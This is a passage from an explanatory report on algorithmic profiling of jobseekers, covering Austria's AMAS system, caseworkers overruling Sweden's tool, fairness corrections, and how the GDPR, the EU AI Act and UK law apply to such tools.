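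Achterhold and colleagues then tried four corrections. The first, reweighing, gives more weight in training to women who did not find work and men who did. The second recodes the data to hide a person's sex. The third limits how strongly the score may vary with sex during training. The fourth keeps the model but changes its predictions by using different cut-offs for women and men. The first three require a new model, so the researchers also trained their own logistic regression for comparison. In the table, a "missed" person is someone the model put in the high group who did not find enough work.

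| Model | Accuracy | People missed | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS as published | 67% | 7% | +19 points |
| AMAS with separate cut-offs | 64% | 11% | +4 |
| New logistic regression | 69% | 13% | +23 |
| … with reweighing | 66% | 11% | +9 |
| … with sex hidden in the data | 64% | 19% | +6 |
| … with a limit in training | 66% | 13% | 0 |
| … with separate cut-offs | 65% | 17% | +3 |

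Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most corrections made the predictions fairer without much loss of performance. All of them narrowed the gap between women and men, but partly by missing more men, and the corrected models are no more accurate than predicting that nobody will find work. With separate cut-offs, the share of women missed by AMAS fell from roughly 19% to 14%, while the share of men rose from almost zero to about 10%. In total, more people would have gone without priority for support.

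### High risk and large benefit

AMS planned to move expensive programmes to the middle group because it believed these programmes did too little for people with low chances of finding work. *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) tested this belief. The Chamber of Labour in Vienna and the Austrian Trade Union Federation paid for the study. The researchers worked out how AMAS would have grouped people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017. They then compared programme participants with similar people who did not take part, following both for up to five years.

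| Programme | Where it raised employment more |
|---|---|
| Wage subsidies for ordinary jobs | Low group |
| Temporary jobs in social enterprises and non-profit projects | Low group |
| Training from outside providers | Middle group in percentage points, low group relative to its starting level |
| Grants for course fees | About equal in percentage points, low group relative to its starting level |

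AMS may have reached the opposite view by looking only at how many participants found work. For example, if 50% of people in the middle group find work after a subsidy and 42% would have done so without it, the subsidy adds 8 percentage points. If the figures for the low group are 25% and 12%, the subsidy adds 13 points there, even though the middle group's success rate is twice as high.

The reverse can also happen, as with Elena and Tomas, where a subsidy did more for the person with better chances. Someone at high risk because of a serious illness may gain little from a computer course, and someone in a town with no vacancies may gain little from any training. Eppel and colleagues found large differences within each of the three groups, and suggest that education and health may be better guides to who benefits than the AMAS group. Their method can account only for recorded differences,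 so motivation could still explain some of the results.

The study supports moving training to the middle group more strongly than any other part of the plan, because training added more percentage points there. The move would still take places away from people in the low group, who gained more relative to their poor starting chances. AMS would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

Risk models may also be wrong about what would happen to a person without help. Past jobseekers got courses and subsidies, and the records include any jobs these led to. Achterhold and colleagues explain that the AMAS score is therefore the chance of finding work if counsellors keep giving out support as before. If AMS withdrew programmes from a group, that group's scores would be too high. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) objects that nobody has properly justified treating risk predictions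 as reliable estimates of how well programmes work.

Services could instead estimate each programme's benefit directly, but there is little evidence of how well this works in practice. In addition to the systems that the three countries abandoned, Körtner and Bonoli describe a German one that is now used only to evaluate programmes. New Zealand has introduced a model of how effective its services are, but has published little about the model's predictions. In 2021, Körtner and Bonoli knew of no employment service using the newer machine-learning methods to estimate programmes' benefits.

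Körtner and Bonoli suggest combining the two kinds of prediction, using the risk score to find the people in most need and the estimated benefits to choose a programme for each of them. Suppose a service has one subsidy, which would raise Tomas's chance of finding work from 20% to 21% or Nadia's from 25% to 34%. A rule that first selects everyone whose chance is below 30% without the subsidy, then picks the person who would gain most, would choose Nadia. Achterhold and colleagues also cite research by Körtner and Bach on allocation rules that aim for the greatest effect while taking account of unequal starting chances.

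### Effects over several years

Like a recommender, a profiling model changes the data its next version learns from. Suppose the model flags a man who would otherwise have been out of work for 14 months, and early help gets him a job after eight. His record then looks like a false positive, so the next model may rate people like him as low risk and stop flagging them. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) develops a theory for predictions that change the outcomes they predict, with German jobseekers as a case study.

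Fairness can also change over time. In *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) simulated a population with two groups, one of which has lower average skills. Employers see all of a person's skills, but the employment service sees only half of them. The service predicts who will take a long time to find work, gives help that raises people's skills, and retrains its model on the results. People with poor predicted prospects spend longer in training and usually gain more from it.

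The researchers compared a model that used group membership with one that did not. The skills gap between the groups narrowed in every scenario under the first model, although it never closed, and hardly changed in most scenarios under the second. However, 10% to 20% of the people whom the first model classed as having poor prospects had good ones and were misclassified only because of their group. This share roughly doubled when employers were biased against the group.

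These results depend heavily on what the service does for people with poor predicted prospects. When it helped only people with good prospects, the gap narrowed least. The researchers did not simulate Austria's plan to put the middle group first, so the results cannot confirm or rule out the downward spiral that Allhutter and colleagues feared. The simulation also assumes that training always raises skills and that there are enough jobs for everyone with the right skills. With fewer jobs, some jobseekers would gain only because others lost out.

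Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, simulated support based on Belgian and Austrian ways of ranking jobseekers. They first estimated ordinary risk scores, then required the model to flag women and men at equal rates, or to identify those at risk equally well in both groups. According to Achterhold and colleagues, the simulations show that meeting these standards is not enough to close the unemployment gap between women and men. Equal predictions do not determine which programmes people get or how well those programmes work for each group.

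## Caseworkers' decisions and legal limits

In most services, software makes a recommendation and a caseworker decides. If caseworkers accept every recommendation, the software is in practice making the decisions, and EU law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Jobseekers lose the benefit of an accurate model when caseworkers reject good recommendations. A service therefore needs to know how often its caseworkers disagree with the software, and why.

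### How often caseworkers overrule the software

In 2014, Poland's employment offices began using a computer questionnaire to assign each jobseeker one of three profiles, which determined the help on offer. Staff could change the profile, but the digital-rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. This does not show that the profiles were right, since staff with little time would also have accepted wrong ones. Poland dropped the system in 2019. Critics had said that it invaded privacy, worsened inequality and explained its decisions too little, according to Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI*.

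Swedish caseworkers departed from their software's recommendations far more often. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. The employment service's tool predicted each person's chance of finding work without help, then recommended searching alone, job-search help from a private company, or more intensive support such as training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it. In 13.5% of cases, their choice between searching alone and joining a programme differed from the recommendation.

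That average combines two very different rates, as caseworkers rejected 9% of the tool's recommendations to search alone and 54% of its recommendations to join a programme. Out of every 1,000 jobseekers, the tool recommended that 908 search alone, and caseworkers put 84 of these in a programme. It recommended a programme for the other 92, and caseworkers had 50 of these search alone.

Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give someone private job-search help that the tool had not recommended. They did not need approval to refuse help that it had recommended, but the service strongly advised against this and required them to record a reason. The table shows the main reasons they gave for sending people to search alone, and how many of these people found full-time work within six months. The estimated average for all jobseekers without a programme was 55.6%.

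| Caseworker's reason | People | Found full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will soon start a job | 1,164 | 79% |
| Has a good chance of finding work alone | 502 | 62% |
| Sits on a company's board, so is not eligible | 448 | 38% |
| Already gets help from an organisation that employers and unions fund | 295 | 39% |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 24% |

Many of these decisions reflected information that the software lacked, rather than disagreement about risk. For example, a caseworker might learn that someone starts a job next month. By contrast, jobseekers who declined a programme were the least likely to find work. A caseworker can insist on a programme, and a jobseeker who still refuses may lose some benefit.

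Profiling is also supposed to make decisions more consistent. *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken* (2014), a Swedish study of how caseworkers use profiling, explains that the help people get should not depend on which caseworker they meet. It still did in 2022, when some caseworkers left 71% of their jobseekers to search alone and others left 97%, although the booking system assigned them similar people.

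### Whether caseworkers improve the decisions

If a service aims its programmes at the people least likely to find work alone, most of the people it leaves to search alone should find work. Rambjer used this test to compare caseworkers' decisions with those the software would have made. The comparison is difficult because caseworkers put some people in programmes whom the software would have left to search alone, and the records do not show whether those people would have found work on their own.

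The booking system makes it possible to estimate how a group of jobseekers would do if they all searched alone. Jobseekers choose a time for their online meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get, so differences between caseworkers' results come mainly from their decisions. Suppose the software would leave a certain group to search alone. When caseworkers leave 80% of the group to search alone, 60% of those people find work. When they leave 90%, 58% do. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimate of 56% for the whole group. The estimate depends on the trend staying linear beyond the observed cases.

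With the same number of people searching alone, the caseworkers' choices gave an employment rate 1.3 percentage points lower than the software's choices would have, but about half a point higher than random choices would have. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the software.

The service's own rules also made the tool less accurate. Its cut-off for recommending a programme rose with the length of a person's unemployment, which shifted places towards people who had been unemployed longest. The recommendations were 1.8 points better than random choice, but would have been 2.8 points better than random choice without this adjustment.

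Overruling the tool also seems to have slowed job finding slightly. Rambjer estimates that a caseworker with the average rate of disagreement reduced the share of people in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points, compared with one who always followed the tool. After 12 months the gap was smaller and could be due to chance, but earnings were still about 3% lower. People often search less while they attend a programme, which could explain part of the early loss, but Rambjer attributes most of it to caseworkers' choice of participants.

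The 62% in the table suggests that the caseworkers could recognise people with good prospects. But in another analysis in the same paper, with only 69 such cases, the rates were lower, at 35% among caseworkers who did worse than the software and 56% among those who did better. Rambjer thinks caseworkers may have had other aims, such as helping the people they thought would gain most, without being able to predict who those people were.

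Caseworkers narrowed the gap in programme recommendations between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. After the caseworkers' decisions, the shares were 15.3% and 12.7%. Rambjer calls the original gap a bias against people born in Sweden because the two groups' chances of finding work did not differ enough to justify it. This assumes that a programme place is a benefit, which it may not be for someone who does not want it. The extra places did not help people born in Sweden find work sooner, and their employment after six months fell.

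The Swedish service replaced this version of the tool in April 2023 because it performed poorly, so the results may not apply to the current one. The study also leaves out people under 25 and those who registered at local offices, who generally had worse prospects. Caseworkers might add more for people whose difficulties do not show up in the records.

The study compares software alone with software plus a caseworker, but not with a caseworker alone. A German study by van den Berg and colleagues, which Bauer and colleagues summarise, compared predictions by a model, caseworkers and jobseekers of who would find work. The model was the most accurate, while caseworkers were too pessimistic and jobseekers too optimistic. Combining the caseworkers' assessments with the model could improve the predictions further.

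Switzerland's results are harder to interpret. Bauer and colleagues report that its tool for choosing programmes never got past the pilot stage, despite some positive effects on employment, because caseworkers doubted its accuracy and refused to use it. Rambjer cites a randomised trial of what seems to be the same tool. The trial found no significant difference in employment because caseworkers rarely followed the recommendations, so it cannot show whether the advice was good.

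No study seems to have shown that a caseworker with a model gets more people into work than either would alone. To test this, a service would have to assign jobseekers at random to a caseworker, a model or both. Leaving some of them to the model alone would raise a legal problem.

### What German caseworkers want

The research institute of Germany's employment service is developing a job recommender that predicts both the chance of a hire and the quality of the job. Bauer and colleagues interviewed caseworkers about it and showed them its top five recommendations for invented jobseekers. The caseworkers generally found the higher-ranked jobs plausible. They said the current matching system was too strict and needed a lot of manual input. It finds few matches when an employer lists many requirements or a jobseeker enters little information.

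The caseworkers wanted to know where suggestions came from and how the system handled factors that could lead to discrimination. They also wanted jobseekers to understand that the suggestions were not binding. In an experiment that Bauer and colleagues summarise, caseworkers similarly favoured software that the service had built itself, that left the decision to them, that they could understand and that saved time.

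These findings come from people who had not used the system in their work, so they show what might persuade caseworkers to try it, but not whether caseworkers would notice a bad recommendation on a busy day. Caseworkers may also accept advice selectively. Bauer and colleagues cite research showing that officials do this, particularly when they have a lot to think about or when following the software would shift responsibility away from them.

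### The GDPR rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The right applies if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the person has explicitly agreed to, or a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

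Refusing Elena a training place or cutting her benefit could be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The order of vacancies on her list probably isn't, because she can still search for others.

A decision falls outside the rule on solely automated decisions only if the caseworker's involvement is real. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, that involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the caseworker must have the authority and competence to change the result. If a caseworker has ten minutes per client and accepts every recommendation without looking at the client's file, the decision is in effect automated, even if a written rule gives the caseworker the last word.

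In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to scores as well. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's chance of repaying a loan, and lenders then decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Whether an employment service's risk score counts as an automated decision would then depend on how strongly its caseworkers rely on it.

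How often caseworkers disagree with a tool is useful evidence of whether they are exercising judgement, although no fixed rate would settle the question. A disagreement rate below 1%, as in Poland, would make it hard to argue that they were. Sweden's rate of 54% for programme recommendations suggests that caseworkers there did exercise judgement. But jobseekers whom the Swedish tool had not recommended for private job-search help could get it only through a committee, so the tool may have come much closer to determining the outcome for them.

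### The Austrian court case

AMAS, Austria's profiling system, became the main test of these rules. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, by Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, examines it in light of the SCHUFA judgment. AMS planned to require its advisers to use the system from January 2021. Advisers would discuss the result with the jobseeker, decide on the support and record any disagreement the jobseeker expressed.

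In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the use of AMAS from its planned start date unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It gave two reasons, according to a ruling by Austria's Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). The first was that profiling creates new information about a person, so a law has to authorise it expressly, and the provisions AMS relied on only described its general tasks.

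The second reason was Article 22. AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the authority considered that they did not bind AMS and that nobody outside AMS could check compliance. It also argued that advisers with less time for each meeting might routinely adopt the computer's result.

AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It held that the law on the employment service already allowed AMS to process the data and assess people's chances, whether or not it used a computer. It also held that Article 22 covered only decisions without any human involvement, and noted that AMS had trained its advisers and given them binding rules. The court treated whether the advisers would follow those rules as a separate question.

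The data protection authority took the case to the Administrative Court, which overturned this judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. The Federal Administrative Court had to examine the case again. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the dispute was about whether the tool would significantly influence the advisers' decisions.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found no prohibited automated decision because advisers kept full authority over the decision and could overrule AMAS using other information. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

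In meetings, advisers could have learned about a jobseeker's motivation, addiction, debt or housing, which AMAS does not take into account. But AMS never introduced the system nationally, so there are no records of how often advisers would have overruled it in ordinary use. The ruling therefore supports tools that leave advisers real authority, but a service whose advisers hardly ever used that authority could still face a challenge.

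AMS did not bring AMAS back after the ruling in its favour. The ban had forced it to delete everything it had developed for the system, and it lost nearly all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that AMS would not revive the project because too much time had passed, and that it would probably use AI today instead of the older regression model. Eurofound writes that the ruling supports "continued use" of AMAS, but the system no longer existed.

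### The Swedish investigation

On 5 November 2026 Swedish media reported that the country's data protection authority, IMY, was investigating the employment service's current profiling tool. Caseworkers use the tool when they decide who joins Rusta och matcha ("prepare and match"), a programme for long-term unemployed people and others who need more help with their job search. IMY opened the investigation after tips from the public and media reports.

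Many of the complaints come from the newspaper Aftonbladet. According to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), it reported that jobseekers do not learn that the tool has profiled them, that the tool is inaccurate, that caseworkers do not know how it works, and that lawyers at the service had resigned in protest. Aftonbladet also described the tool as discriminating against jobseekers, according to Lund's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (2026).

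*How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match*, a web page from the Swedish Public Employment Service, describes the tool's recommendation as one part of a broader assessment by a caseworker. The tool can classify someone as too close to the labour market for the programme, suitable for it, or in need of more thorough support. The page lists 16 kinds of data the tool uses, including age, gender, country of birth and any disability that reduces the person's ability to work.

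The page also states that the tool profiles people, but this does not disprove the complaint about secrecy, because people with a right to this information may never find the page. Rambjer writes that in 2022 the service told jobseekers about profiling when they registered, so IMY will have to establish what people see now and whether they understand it.

IMY is asking five questions:

- Is the tool lawful?
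- Is it necessary?
- How does it work?
- Does it make automated decisions?
- Has the service told jobseekers how it uses their data?

According to Wallenrud (2026), in *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*, the question of necessity includes whether the service collects more data than it needs. Including country of birth can make a tool more accurate, but the service may still have to justify using it. The service gives "public interests" and "exercise of official authority" as its legal bases, and IMY is checking whether they are sufficient, a question similar to the first part of the Austrian dispute.

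Six IMY staff planned to spend 24 November at the service, watching a live demonstration and questioning managers, lawyers and technical staff. Interviews with caseworkers were to follow over the next few weeks. The interviews may reveal more than the demonstration, because IMY cannot tell from the service's rules alone whether caseworkers feel free to disagree. IMY could also ask for current figures on how often they disagree.

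The earlier version's record gives some support to the complaint about accuracy. That version classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. A manual check also found that 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or full-time studies that the service had never entered in its registers, so the tool's training data were incomplete. The 2023 update may have improved the tool, but Rambjer's figures do not cover the updated version.

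No outcome has been reported yet. If IMY finds violations, it could require the service to make changes. After IMY intervened in an earlier case, Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a model that chose people for benefit-fraud checks, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply even when a person makes the final decision. An annex lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. In employment, these include recruiting or selecting people, in particular targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In public services, they include public authorities' use of AI to judge whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services.

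A tool on the list can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exemption does not cover tools that profile people. The table shows how these rules apply to the main tools that employment services use.

| Tool | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying job adverts | Not high-risk | It does not assess people |
| Turning CVs into lists of skills | Depends on use | Organising text can be a narrow task, but evaluating candidates is not |
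| Recommending vacancies to jobseekers | High-risk | It targets job adverts at individuals |
| Shortlisting candidates for employers | High-risk | It filters and evaluates candidates |
| Profiling that affects access to programmes | High-risk if the programme is an essential public service | The exemption does not cover profiling |

Bauer and colleagues treat their German job recommender as high-risk. The status of profiling tools is less certain, because an employment service could argue that a CV-writing course is not an essential service. The Act also applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A points formula with weights that staff set by hand, like France Travail's, may therefore fall outside the Act even though it affects the same jobseekers.

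The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into use under its own name. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for bias and write technical documentation. They must also design the system to keep logs, be accurate and secure, and allow human oversight. An employment service that builds its own tool is the provider, while a service that buys one can usually rely on the supplier to do this.

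A service that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Before first use, a public body must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. People have a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

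The staff who oversee the system must have the training and authority to do so. Providers must design it so that these staff can ignore or reverse its output and are aware that people tend to rely on it too much. These requirements go further than Article 22 because they apply to every high-risk system, not only where the computer decides alone. Logs of searches and results would also supply much of the evidence that the Barcelona auditors lacked.

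These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030 under the 2024 text. The postponement does not affect the GDPR, so IMY can act on the Swedish tool now.

### The United Kingdom's rules

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The 2025 Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

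British law now generally permits significant automated decisions with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them challenge it and let them ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Those limits would apply to a tool like AMAS, which uses data on health impairments, if advisers had no meaningful role.

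Without such data, a British service could let software refuse someone a course and offer a human review afterwards. In the EU, a service would usually need a specific law to do the same. The British approach protects people who know they can object and are willing to, but it may work less well for jobseekers who do not realise that a computer made the decision or who are afraid of losing their benefit if they complain.
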